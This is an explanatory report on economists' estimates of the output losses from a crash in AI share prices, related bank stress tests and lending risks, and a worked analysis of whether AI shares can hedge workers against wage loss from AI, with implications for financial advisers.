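Economists at international organisations and central banks use crash scenarios to estimate the damage from a larger fall in AI shares than that of autumn 2026. Recent estimates of the loss in a single year range from about 0.7% to 1.3% of world output and from about 1.6% to 2.5% of American output. A loss at the upper end would probably mean a recession in the United States.

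### From share prices to lost output

The modellers first choose how far share prices and investment fall. In the model, households that have lost wealth then spend less, companies that cannot borrow cheaply invest less, and some borrowers default. The model combines these effects to project output and unemployment. In a stress test, the authorities also apply those projections to each bank's loans and check how much capital it would have left.

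The effect of lost household wealth is the easiest to work out. Suppose American households own shares worth $60 trillion, prices fall by 30%, and households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose. Their spending then falls by

$60 trillion × 0.30 × 0.03 = $540 billion

This is just under 2% of American GDP in 2024. The $60 trillion is realistic, since Econbrowser's *What If?* put households' shares and mutual funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025 and prices have risen since. The 3 cents is an assumption, and the fall would be $360 billion at 2 cents or $900 billion at 5 cents. Wealthy people own most of the shares and may hardly change how they live, while someone about to retire may cut back sharply.

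American output would at first fall by less than spending, because some of the lost spending would have gone to imports. Output could then fall further as businesses that lost customers laid off staff.

Lower AI investment would hurt other countries more than America. If the five largest data-centre builders cut their planned spending of $755 billion by a third, or about $250 billion, much of the lost revenue would have gone to Asian manufacturers. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand* therefore forecasts that the loss of consumer spending in America would far exceed the effect of lower AI investment.

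A lender's expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the part of the loan it cannot recover. If 8% of a bank's loans default and it recovers half of each, it loses $4 of every $100 it has lent. If the bank started with $10 of its own money for every $100 of loans, it has $6 left, and the authorities compare that with the minimum they require.

### The main estimates

The IMF published three scenarios for AI with its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), described in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). In the best one, AI raises productivity and growth while inflation stays under control. In another, AI works but chip makers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the gains arrive. In the bust, AI or the profits from it fall far short of expectations and investors lose confidence. The IMF did not say which scenario was most likely.

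The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a broader scenario in December. It assumes that energy stays expensive, share prices around the world fall further and investors demand more reward for risk. In its main forecast, the OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The scenario would lower that growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026).

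Gita Gopinath, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of GDP (quoted in Ara). Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, and American growth would fall by up to two percentage points, according to India Weekly. In *The Third Wave*, a speech at an Atlanta Fed conference, Gopinath (2026) raised the estimated fall in American growth to 2.5 points. That figure is her own calculation, not the result of a Federal Reserve stress test.

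Yicai reports a further estimate by Ana Galvao of Bloomberg, who assumed a smaller fall in share prices and a pause in data-centre investment.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | AI disappoints; American investment, Asian exports, share prices and the dollar fall | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| OECD, December 2026 | Expensive energy, lower share prices, higher reward for risk | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
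| Gopinath, October 2025 | Share prices fall as they did after 2000 | American growth up to 2 points lower; losses of $20 trillion in America and $15 trillion abroad |
| Gopinath, May 2026 | The same | American GDP 2.5 points lower |
| The Economist | The same | American spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | American shares fall 20%, credit becomes more expensive, data-centre investment pauses | World GDP 1.3% lower in the first year; American growth close to zero |
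| Bank of England, exercise on private markets | Deep global recession; AI valuations fall and AI development is slower | Due in 2027 |
| ECB, May 2026 | Severe worldwide shock to private credit | Limited direct losses in the euro area, larger ones if the shock spreads |

### Why the figures differ

Economists who assume a repeat of 2000 use different falls in prices. Econbrowser uses a drop of 26%, which would cost households about $13 trillion. Gopinath's estimated loss of $20 trillion is 39% of the same holdings. The Indicator from Planet Money (2025), an NPR podcast, described her scenario as a market fall of 50–60% over two years.

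The estimates seem to differ less in how households would react than in how much wealth would be lost. According to The Indicator, Gopinath expected the crash to take 3.5 percentage points off consumption growth. If consumption is two thirds of GDP, that is about $670 billion, or 3.3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost. At the same rate, The Economist's estimate of 1.6% of GDP would imply a loss of about $14 trillion. An adviser comparing two such estimates should therefore check the assumed loss of wealth first.

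Estimates of foreign losses depend on what counts as a foreign holding. Gopinath put foreign holdings of American shares at $41 trillion in May 2026, equal to 44% of the rest of the world's GDP and about twice the percentage before the 2008 crisis. The Economist used $18 trillion.

Galvao assumed the smallest fall in share prices, but the world still loses $1.6 trillion in the first year of her scenario. If American households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, a 20% fall would lower their spending by $360 billion. Most of the damage must therefore come from other sources, such as the pause in construction, more expensive credit and businesses postponing decisions because of uncertainty. Galvao said the loss could be larger if banks could not operate normally.

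The OECD's two yearly reductions leave world output about 1.3% lower by the end of 2028, which is close to the loss from the IMF's bust in one year. The IMF also measures its bust against a forecast that already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The total fall from today's pace of AI investment would therefore be larger than the scenario's figure.

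### What central banks are testing

In its exercise, the Bank of England examines how a severe global recession would spread through private markets, including private credit, to asset managers, investors and banks. The exercise covers how these firms' reactions affect one another, which an ordinary stress test does not. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the recession starts with a supply and geopolitical shock, and that lower AI valuations are only one part of the scenario. The results will therefore not show how much damage an AI crash would do by itself.

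The Bank is also discussing whether its next exercise of this kind should cover AI turmoil, but had not decided by October. A separate test in 2027 will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test concerns cyberattacks and interrupted services, so a bank could do well in it and still lose heavily on loans to data-centre developers.

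The Federal Reserve's yearly test of large banks assumes a severe recession with steep falls in share and property prices. It captures many of the losses banks would suffer in an AI crash, but not those of the insurers and private credit funds that hold much of the riskier AI debt. The Fed's November count of data-centre commitments does not estimate lenders' losses. The ECB's May simulation covered private credit, but the shock it simulated was not specifically a failure of AI.

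### Missing debts and shrinking collateral

The accuracy of a loss estimate depends on how complete the list of loans is. If regulators know about $50 billion of loans to a group of developers but not about another $50 billion from private credit funds, a model that assumes a 20% loss will produce an estimate of $10 billion when the true loss is $20 billion. The estimate will also leave out the banks that lent to those funds.

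Leaving out the trillions of dollars that AI companies have promised to pay under leases and purchase contracts causes a similar error. Suppose a company earns 100 a year before interest and rent, and pays interest of 10. If its earnings fell by 30%, it would still have 60 left after interest. But if it also had to start paying 65 a year for data centres it no longer needs, it would be 5 short. A model that counts only the debt already on the company's balance sheet would miss this shortfall.

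Chips are also poor security for a long loan. The OECD found, according to Yicai, that the computing power a dollar buys in the most advanced AI chips has grown by 49% a year. If second-hand prices fully reflected this, a chip would be worth 67% of its original price after one year, 45% after two and 30% after three. If a lender lent 70% of the price and received no repayments, the chip would be worth less than the loan after a year, even without a crash. Older chips may keep more of their value while computing power is scarce, but a crash would probably end the scarcity.

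### Several shocks at once

Two shocks together can do more damage than separate tests of each suggest. Suppose a bank has 12 of its own money for every 100 of loans, and regulators require it to have at least 8. It would lose 3 in an AI crash and 3 in a crisis in energy and bond markets. Either loss alone would leave it with 9, enough to pass, but both would leave it with 6, and it would have to raise money or cut lending.

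The IMF has a separate scenario for commodity and bond markets, whereas the OECD combines energy and share prices in one scenario. In November the Bank of England judged that several weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. The IMF's October review of financial stability also listed expensive AI assets, growing debt, higher government borrowing costs and large cyberattacks together as major risks, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026).

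A serious AI failure could itself be one of the shocks. In OECD modelling for the United States, a single incident, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, causes direct losses of between $11 billion and $85 billion. That is far less than a $540 billion fall in consumer spending, but an attack that frightened depositors or investors could cost much more than the direct losses.

### If AI succeeds and borrowers suffer

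None of the official exercises described here models a case in which AI works well, its owners prosper, and lenders lose money on the companies and workers it displaces. The IMF's best scenario combines rapid adoption with strong growth, while in the Bank of England's exercise, AI development slows. Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, warns in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base, but she offers this as advice to governments, not as a scenario with estimated losses.

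Suppose a bank has 10 of its own money for every 100 it has lent, and 25 of that 100 went to software companies and office workers. If 16% of those loans default and the bank recovers half of each, it loses 2, a fifth of its own money. This could happen while AI shares are at a record high, so a scenario that begins with a fall in their price would miss the loss.

A standard recession test captures part of this danger, because a mortgage holder who loses a job may default whatever the reason. But it usually assumes that interest rates fall and that jobs return within a few years. If AI raised growth and interest rates while replacing workers, borrowers would have less income and higher payments, and their old jobs might never return. Regulators could test this by combining high share prices and strong growth with falling wages in certain occupations. The results would depend on which occupations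 they chose, and they have little evidence so far to guide that choice. Georgieva writes that AI has had no apparent effect on the overall job market yet, although employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10% fewer people in highly exposed occupations.

### What authorities can do

Authorities can require banks to fund more of their lending with their own money in good times and relax the requirement in a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has kept this extra buffer at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). In a simplified example, a bank has 12 of its own money for 100 of loans and must keep 12%, including the 2% buffer. If it loses 2 on its loans, it has 10 of its own money for the remaining 98. That supports only 83 of loans at 12%, so the bank must cut lending by about 15. If the authority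 releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 10% and the bank does not have to cut lending.

The buffer may make loans more expensive, because equity costs a bank more than deposits. It can also push risky loans towards private credit funds, which do not have to hold the buffer. If an authority waits for clear signs of trouble before raising it, the increase may reduce lending just as the economy weakens.

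Georgieva also recommends concentration requirements, which limit how much a lender can risk on one borrower or group. The largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. The Bank of England puts the share at around 8% for 2026, or more than $305 billion (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). But a lender can stay within the concentration limit for each of ten developers and still lose money on all ten if they rely on rent from the same AI lab.

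Better disclosure would help lenders notice such links. Regulators could require companies to publish when their leases and guarantees fall due, and funds to report what they own and owe. Companies object that this is expensive and reveals their plans to competitors. Disclosure can also start a run, because investors who learn that one fund holds bad loans may withdraw their money at once. This risk is a reason to require disclosure before a crisis, when investors have time to react and the fund has time to raise cash.

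Once panic starts, a central bank can lend cash against good collateral or buy bonds that nobody else will buy. This helps a fund whose bonds will repay 100 but would fetch only 85 today. It cannot rescue the owner of a data centre that has permanently lost its tenants, and officials may struggle to tell the two cases apart. Investors who expect support may also borrow more beforehand. Central banks try to discourage this by charging a high interest rate and lending less than the collateral is worth, but terms that are too strict deter firms that need help.

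Limits on leverage reduce the need for such support. If prices fall by 10%, a fund that had assets of 100 must sell 40 to return to leverage of 5, but only 20 to return to leverage of 3. But limits also reduce the number of buyers. Hedge funds borrow heavily to trade government bonds, so governments might have to pay higher interest if the funds bought less. Regulators would also have to phase limits in, because a sudden limit would force the sales it is meant to prevent.

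### Less room for a rescue in 2026

Cutting interest rates and taxes would be harder now than it was after the internet boom ended. During 2001, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%, and Congress cut taxes while the budget was in surplus.

The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026. It does not expect core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to return to 2% in the United States or the euro area until mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A central bank that cuts rates while prices are rising this fast risks making inflation last longer. A crash would lower demand and inflation, which would allow some cuts. Deciding whether to cut would be hardest if oil prices rose at the same time. The IMF's main forecast assumes the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, reopens in March 2027.

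American federal debt is 108% of GDP, compared with about 40% before the 2008 crisis, according to Gopinath. A rescue package worth 2.5% of GDP would raise it only to about 110%. The greater danger is that investors might demand higher interest on all the debt. Once the government had refinanced all of it, each extra percentage point of interest would cost about 1.1% of GDP a year, compared with 0.4% at the pre-2008 debt level. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields are already near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and the OECD notes that earlier support measures have added to the strain on public finances.

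Investors still bought Treasuries for safety during the autumn sell-off, but they might not in a larger crash. Private investors have replaced central banks as the main foreign buyers of new Treasuries, and Gopinath considers their demand more volatile. If these investors sold Treasuries along with AI shares, the government's borrowing costs would rise just as its tax revenue fell. The Federal Reserve could buy the bonds to calm the market, but that would put money into the economy while it was trying to bring inflation down.

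## AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Many workers risk being replaced if AI succeeds, whereas official crash estimates concern people who lose money when AI disappoints. If AI shares rise when AI replaces workers, they could make up for some of the lost wages. Whether a client should buy the shares as insurance depends on the client's job, the price of the shares and who ends up with the profits from AI.

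### Why households might pay extra for AI shares

The Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a household that prices all publicly traded shares. A separate group owns private AI companies, which the household cannot buy into. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If one happens, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so its own consumption falls by 25%.

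AI companies at first pay 15% of all dividends. A singularity raises this to 32% of a larger total, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times the earlier level, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times. The household is very averse to risk, so after losing a quarter of its consumption, it values an extra dollar about 3.16 times as much as before (0.75^(−4)). Suppose a contract pays $100 after a singularity and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a singularity is 1%, the expected payment is $1, but the household would pay about $3 for the contract.

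The same reasoning gives the ratio of a share's price P to its yearly dividend D:

P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [1 − p + p(1 − ξ)mG]

Here β is the weight the household gives to next year compared with this year (0.96), g is normal growth (2%) and γ is risk aversion (4). The yearly chance of a singularity is p, and ξ is the chance that it causes extinction. If people survive, dividends grow by the factor G and an extra dollar is worth m times as much as before. With p at 1% and no extinction risk, A is 0.93 for non-AI shares, so they cost 13.3 times their dividends.

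The formula gives a ratio of about 76 for AI shares, which is far too high. The formula assumes that their dividends would more than triple in every later singularity, even after AI companies already paid most of the economy's dividends. Chen therefore calculated the AI ratios in the table step by step.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares |
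|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk lowers the ratios because insurance is worthless if nobody is alive to collect it. It lowers them more for AI shares, since more of their value comes from what they would pay after a singularity.

The extra price also depends on the household being unable to buy shares in private AI companies. If it could buy enough to keep its share of total consumption, a singularity would make it 50% richer, and an extra dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to it as before. The formula would then give a ratio of about 9 for both kinds of share. Some of the companies that will profit from AI may not exist yet, a point Chen takes from a 2012 model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas. Others exist and may go public. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which let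 ordinary savers buy part of a leading developer. In this model, that improves their insurance and should reduce the extra price they pay for other AI shares.

Chen chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. In a preface, he points out a mistake in a later result but none in the price formula.

If investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance, those shares should earn less on average than other shares in years without a singularity. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that from January 2024 to April 2026, the shares most exposed to growth in AI use beat the least exposed by 0.6% a week. Chen's argument could still be right, because prices rise while investors are coming to value the insurance more. Investors may also have been raising their profit forecasts, and two years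 of data are too little to distinguish between these explanations.

Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that AI could instead lower share prices, because so much of the market now depends on it that investors may want safer portfolios and demand a higher return on shares. These investors fear a bust, whereas Chen's mainly fear that AI will replace them. An adviser has to consider both dangers for each client.

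### A calculation for two workers

Suppose two clients each have savings of 100 to divide between AI shares and bonds. One is an office worker whose job AI might take over, and the other works for an AI company. The table shows their wages and the final value of each 1 invested.

| Outcome | Probability | Office worker's wage | AI-company employee's wage | AI shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
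| AI replaces many workers | 20% | 40 | 160 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| AI spreads gradually | 50% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| AI bust | 30% | 90 | 50 | 0.4 | 1.02 |

AI shares return 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.02 on average, the same as bonds. A client who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

If the office worker puts x into AI shares and the rest into bonds, wages and savings together come to

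- 40 + 2x + 1.02(100 − x) = 142 + 0.98x if AI replaces many workers
- 100 + x + 1.02(100 − x) = 202 − 0.02x if AI spreads gradually
- 90 + 0.4x + 1.02(100 − x) = 192 − 0.62x in a bust

Assume that the client's satisfaction, or utility, is the logarithm of this total. An extra dollar is then worth 1 divided by the total, so it is worth more to a poorer client. The best x is the one at which moving another dollar into AI shares adds as much expected utility in the first outcome as it costs in the other two:

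0.2 × 0.98/(142 + 0.98x) = 0.5 × 0.02/(202 − 0.02x) + 0.3 × 0.62/(192 − 0.62x)

With no AI shares, the left side is 0.00138 and the right side is 0.00102, so the worker should buy some. The two sides are equal, at 0.00113, when x is about 32, so the worker should put about 32% of savings into AI shares.

| Office worker's total | Bonds only | 32 in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers | 142 | 173 |
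| AI spreads gradually | 202 | 201 |
| AI bust | 192 | 172 |

The average is 187 either way, but the worst outcome improves by 30. This benefit is modest, worth about as much to the worker as an extra 1 in every outcome, so a fund that charged 1% of total savings more than the bonds would use up nearly all of it. A much more cautious worker would choose nearly the same amount of AI shares, because they have the same average return as the bonds and insurance is the only reason to hold them.

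An AI-company employee who holds only bonds would have totals of 262, 202 and 152 in the three outcomes. The first dollar in AI shares would add 0.00075 in the first outcome and subtract 0.00127 in the others, so the employee should hold none. The shares would pay the most when the employee's wages are already high and lose the most when wages are low.

Many such employees already own shares in their employer. Fortune describes how a young employee's salary, bonus, career and shares can all depend on the same company. If half of the employee's savings were in AI shares, a bust would leave them with a total of 121 instead of 152. Selling the shares may mean a large tax bill, and may not be possible in the first months after the company goes public.

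### How sensitive the result is

Small changes to the assumptions can remove the office worker's reason to hold AI shares, or more than double the recommended holding.

| Change to the example | Office worker's best holding of AI shares |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Chance of replacement 25%, chance of a bust 25% | 77% |
| Chance of replacement 15%, chance of a bust 35% | 0% |
| AI shares cost 5% more | 7% |
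| Wage in a bust is 50 instead of 90 | 8% |
| A tax takes half of the gain on AI shares if AI replaces many workers | 0% |
| Public shareholders gain nothing if AI replaces many workers | 0% |

Other investors may want the same insurance and bid up its price. The office worker should buy no AI shares if they cost over 6.5% more than in the example. Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* argues that, in practice, investors already expect highly capable AI and have bid up the shares, so an AI-heavy portfolio could lose a lot if the technology disappoints. Since nobody can observe fundamental value, an adviser cannot tell whether clients are overpaying by 5%.

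In the last row of the table, AI replaces workers but the profits go to private developers, customers or suppliers. AI shares then return 1 in that outcome and 0.82 on average, and they return less than bonds in every outcome. If their price fell by about a fifth, their average return would again match bonds, and the worker should hold about 16% in AI shares. That is half the original amount, because the shares would no longer return more when AI replaces workers than when it spreads gradually.

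To reduce this risk, the worker could buy a wider range of companies that might profit from AI. But a fund of public shares cannot include companies that are still private or do not exist yet. A software employee who owned Nvidia shares as insurance would have lost money on 3 February 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell along with software shares.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

If AI were already moving income from workers to owners, labour's share of income would be falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share at 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The decline continued in the third quarter, when the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

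Workers' share of income is also falling on a broader measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on track to make up less than half of gross domestic income in 2026, for the first time since records began in 1929. The rest includes taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which is high for data centres, as well as profit.

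AI is unlikely to explain most of the decline in labour's share, since much of it happened in the 2000s. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, in a pattern similar to earlier recessions and recoveries. The share fell within industries, rather than because industries that need few workers grew. AI could also lower labour's share within an industry, but the New York Fed economists saw little evidence that this decline would develop differently from earlier ones. They wrote before the second-quarter figure appeared.

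Part of the decline in labour's share of income may reflect only a change in how people report their income. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared cites work by Zidar and Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to tax changes that led business owners to report their pay as profit. A doctor who owns a practice and starts reporting her pay this way lowers labour's measured share even if she earns the same as before.

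A worker who wants insurance also needs to know what happens to wages, which can rise while labour's share of output falls. If output grows by 4% and the share drops by 1.6%, total pay still grows by about 2.3%. American hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Labour's share fell by about a sixth over 26 years, from 63.9% to 52.8%, whereas Chen's singularity halves the household's share of consumption at once. Owners have therefore gained relative to workers, which makes owning shares more important, but the data do not show the sudden loss that AI shares are supposed to insure against.

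### Taxes, seizure and political opposition

A government that had to support many displaced workers would probably seek the money from those who had profited from AI. In the example, a tax of just over a quarter of the gain on AI shares in the first outcome would be enough to remove the office worker's reason to hold them. Nationalisation or a cap on AI companies' profits would have the same effect. ITIF's *The false panic over workers' declining share of income* disputes the alarm about labour's share but quotes the congressman Ro Khanna, who wants to ensure that AI's gains "do not simply go to the existing capital class".

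A public programme might return the money to the same workers. If it raised the office worker's income in the first outcome from 40 to about 91, the worker would not need AI shares. In Chen's model, the promise of such payments lowers the price of AI shares, so investors who had paid extra for the shares as insurance would lose money.

Chen also describes a more extreme singularity, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of its earlier level, so without help its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would raise the household's to 3.5 times the original level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. This assumes that the government is able and willing to tax the owners. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum post, calls a universal basic income one of the standard answers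 to unemployment caused by AI, but argues that money and prices would still exist in a very rich economy. Someone who doubts that the government will pay therefore still has a reason to own capital.

Another political risk is that voters stop AI before it pays shareholders anything. Chen argues that households that cannot insure themselves may rationally try to block AI even if it would make society richer. He says this result is wrong as written, though it holds if there is no risk of extinction. In the example, such restrictions would make a bust more likely and quickly reduce the best holding of AI shares.

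### Forced sales and small savings

AI shares could also fall before AI replaces anyone. A client who loses a job in a bust and has no cash may have to sell at 0.4 and would miss any later recovery. In the example, the best holding drops from 32% to 8% if the wage in a bust is 50 instead of 90. Such a client needs enough cash or short-term bonds to cover rent and debts before buying AI shares. Borrowing to buy the shares would make a forced sale much more likely.

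Research on saving over a lifetime supports this caution. Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, in *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, found that the possibility of disability or long-term unemployment leads people to take less investment risk early in their working lives. *Labor Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles* gives a similar explanation for why young workers, who often change jobs and are unsure how their careers will go, hold fewer risky assets than would be optimal in simpler models. These studies concern risky investments in general, whereas Chen's argument applies only to shares that rise when the client's job is in danger. AI shares could rise if a young clerk's job disappears in an AI boom, but fall if it disappears in an ordinary recession.

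AI shares provide little insurance for people with small savings. If the office worker had savings of 10 instead of 100, putting everything into AI shares would raise the total in the first outcome only from 50 to 60. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 6.1 million American workers, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. Exposure means only that AI could change their tasks, and many may keep their jobs. Those who lose them will probably need training or public support more than an investment strategy.

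### The AI shares clients already own

Many clients already own AI shares through index funds. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, so an office worker with 64 in an S&P 500 fund has about 32 in AI shares. AI companies make up at least a quarter of a world fund, not counting Asian chip makers.

For the AI-company employee, by contrast, an ordinary index fund adds to a risk the employee should avoid, so bonds or a fund with fewer technology companies would be a better fit. Neither calculation is exact, since the other companies in an index could gain from cheaper AI or fall with everything else in a crash.

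Clients who ask a chatbot for advice may end up with even more AI shares. *AI managed household portfolios* found that language models recommend undiversified portfolios of large technology companies whose share prices have recently risen. Media attention explained the recommendations better than investment skill did, and the portfolios earned no extra return after adjusting for risk.

### Pension funds, insurers and governments

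Institutions earn no wages, so an adviser has to replace the wage column with the payments each institution must make and the income it expects.

A defined-benefit pension fund promises its members set pensions. Suppose it has assets of 100 and pensions worth 90 today, due in 15 years on average. If long-term interest rates fall by one percentage point, the value of the pensions rises to about 104 and the fund is short of money, whether or not AI shares have risen. Long-term bonds are a closer match because they would gain value along with the pensions. AI shares help mainly if job losses reduce the contributions the fund relies on, or if the employer backing the fund might fail because of AI.

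In a defined-contribution scheme, members take the gains and losses themselves, so the calculation for the two workers applies. But the trustees have to choose one standard fund for many people. They could justify holding more AI shares in a scheme for clerical workers than in one for chip engineers. Retired members have no wages to insure, so AI shares offer them only a chance of a higher return, and they have less time to recover from a bust.

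A life insurer with assets of 100 and liabilities of 92 has capital of 8. If it puts 10 into AI shares, it loses 6 of that capital in a bust. A mortgage insurer, which pays lenders when borrowers default, has a better reason to hold AI shares. Suppose it expects 10 in extra claims if AI replaces many workers. Holding 10 in AI shares instead of bonds would then earn it 9.8 more, enough to cover nearly all of those claims. In a bust, the shares would leave it 6.2 worse off than bonds, while the recession would also increase claims. The insurer could hold the shares only if it had enough capital to survive both.

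A government's position often resembles the office worker's, because it taxes wages and pays people who lose their jobs. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 in wages taxed at 30% and 40 in profits taxed at 20%, which brings in 26. If 20 moves from wages to profits, revenue falls to 24. The government could restore it without buying any shares by raising the tax on profits to just over 23%. This works less well if the profits belong to foreign companies, so a country that imports its AI has a stronger reason to own foreign AI shares through a public fund. Ireland, whose tax revenue already depends on large technology companies, is more like the AI-company employee and would do better to keep its public savings in other assets.

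### What advisers must find out and disclose

Financial advisers in many countries must make sure that their recommendations are suitable for the client, though the details vary by country and type of client. EU rules require advisers to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses and goals. In the United States, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers have a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty.

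A standard questionnaire about attitudes to risk would not distinguish the office worker from the AI-company employee, who could give identical answers. To judge whether AI shares suit a client, the adviser also needs to know

- how the client's income would change if AI replaced workers, and how it would change in a bust
- how much the client already has in AI shares through index funds, a pension or an employer
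- when the client will need the money, and what debts fall due before then

The answers about wages are guesses. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* helps a little by using employers' share prices to estimate which occupations investors associate with gains from AI. Jobs that involve persuading or instructing people scored higher, and analytical jobs scored lower. But an employer can profit from AI by cutting wages, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that workers will earn more.

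Disclosure covers fees and conflicts of interest, such as higher pay for selling an AI fund than a bond fund. An insurer promises a set payment after a defined event, but AI shareholders have no such promise. An adviser who describes AI shares as insurance should therefore also explain to the client when they would not pay out. The shares could fall at the same time as wages, or the client could lose their job to AI without public shareholders getting richer.

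The two workers need different portfolios because, in each worker's worst outcome, AI shares would help the office worker and hurt the employee. Only a table of outcomes shows this difference. In the most likely outcome, AI spreads gradually and bonds do slightly better than AI shares for both clients. A forecast based on averages gives 1.02 for both investments, so it provides no reason to choose between them.

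Forecasters disagree widely about transformative AI, and a change of five percentage points in the chance of replacement moves the office worker's best holding from 32% to either zero or 77%. An adviser should give the client this range along with the 32% figure, which alone would make the advice look far more precise than it is.

An adviser can also use the table without probabilities, by finding the holding that makes the worst outcome as good as possible. For the office worker this is about 31, which gives a total of 173 both when AI replaces many workers and in a bust. The method gives the same holding even if the chance of replacement is one in a thousand, so it suits only outcomes that the client and adviser both take seriously. If they keep the table, they can later correct any wage, price or tax assumption that turns out to be wrong and see whether the portfolio should change.
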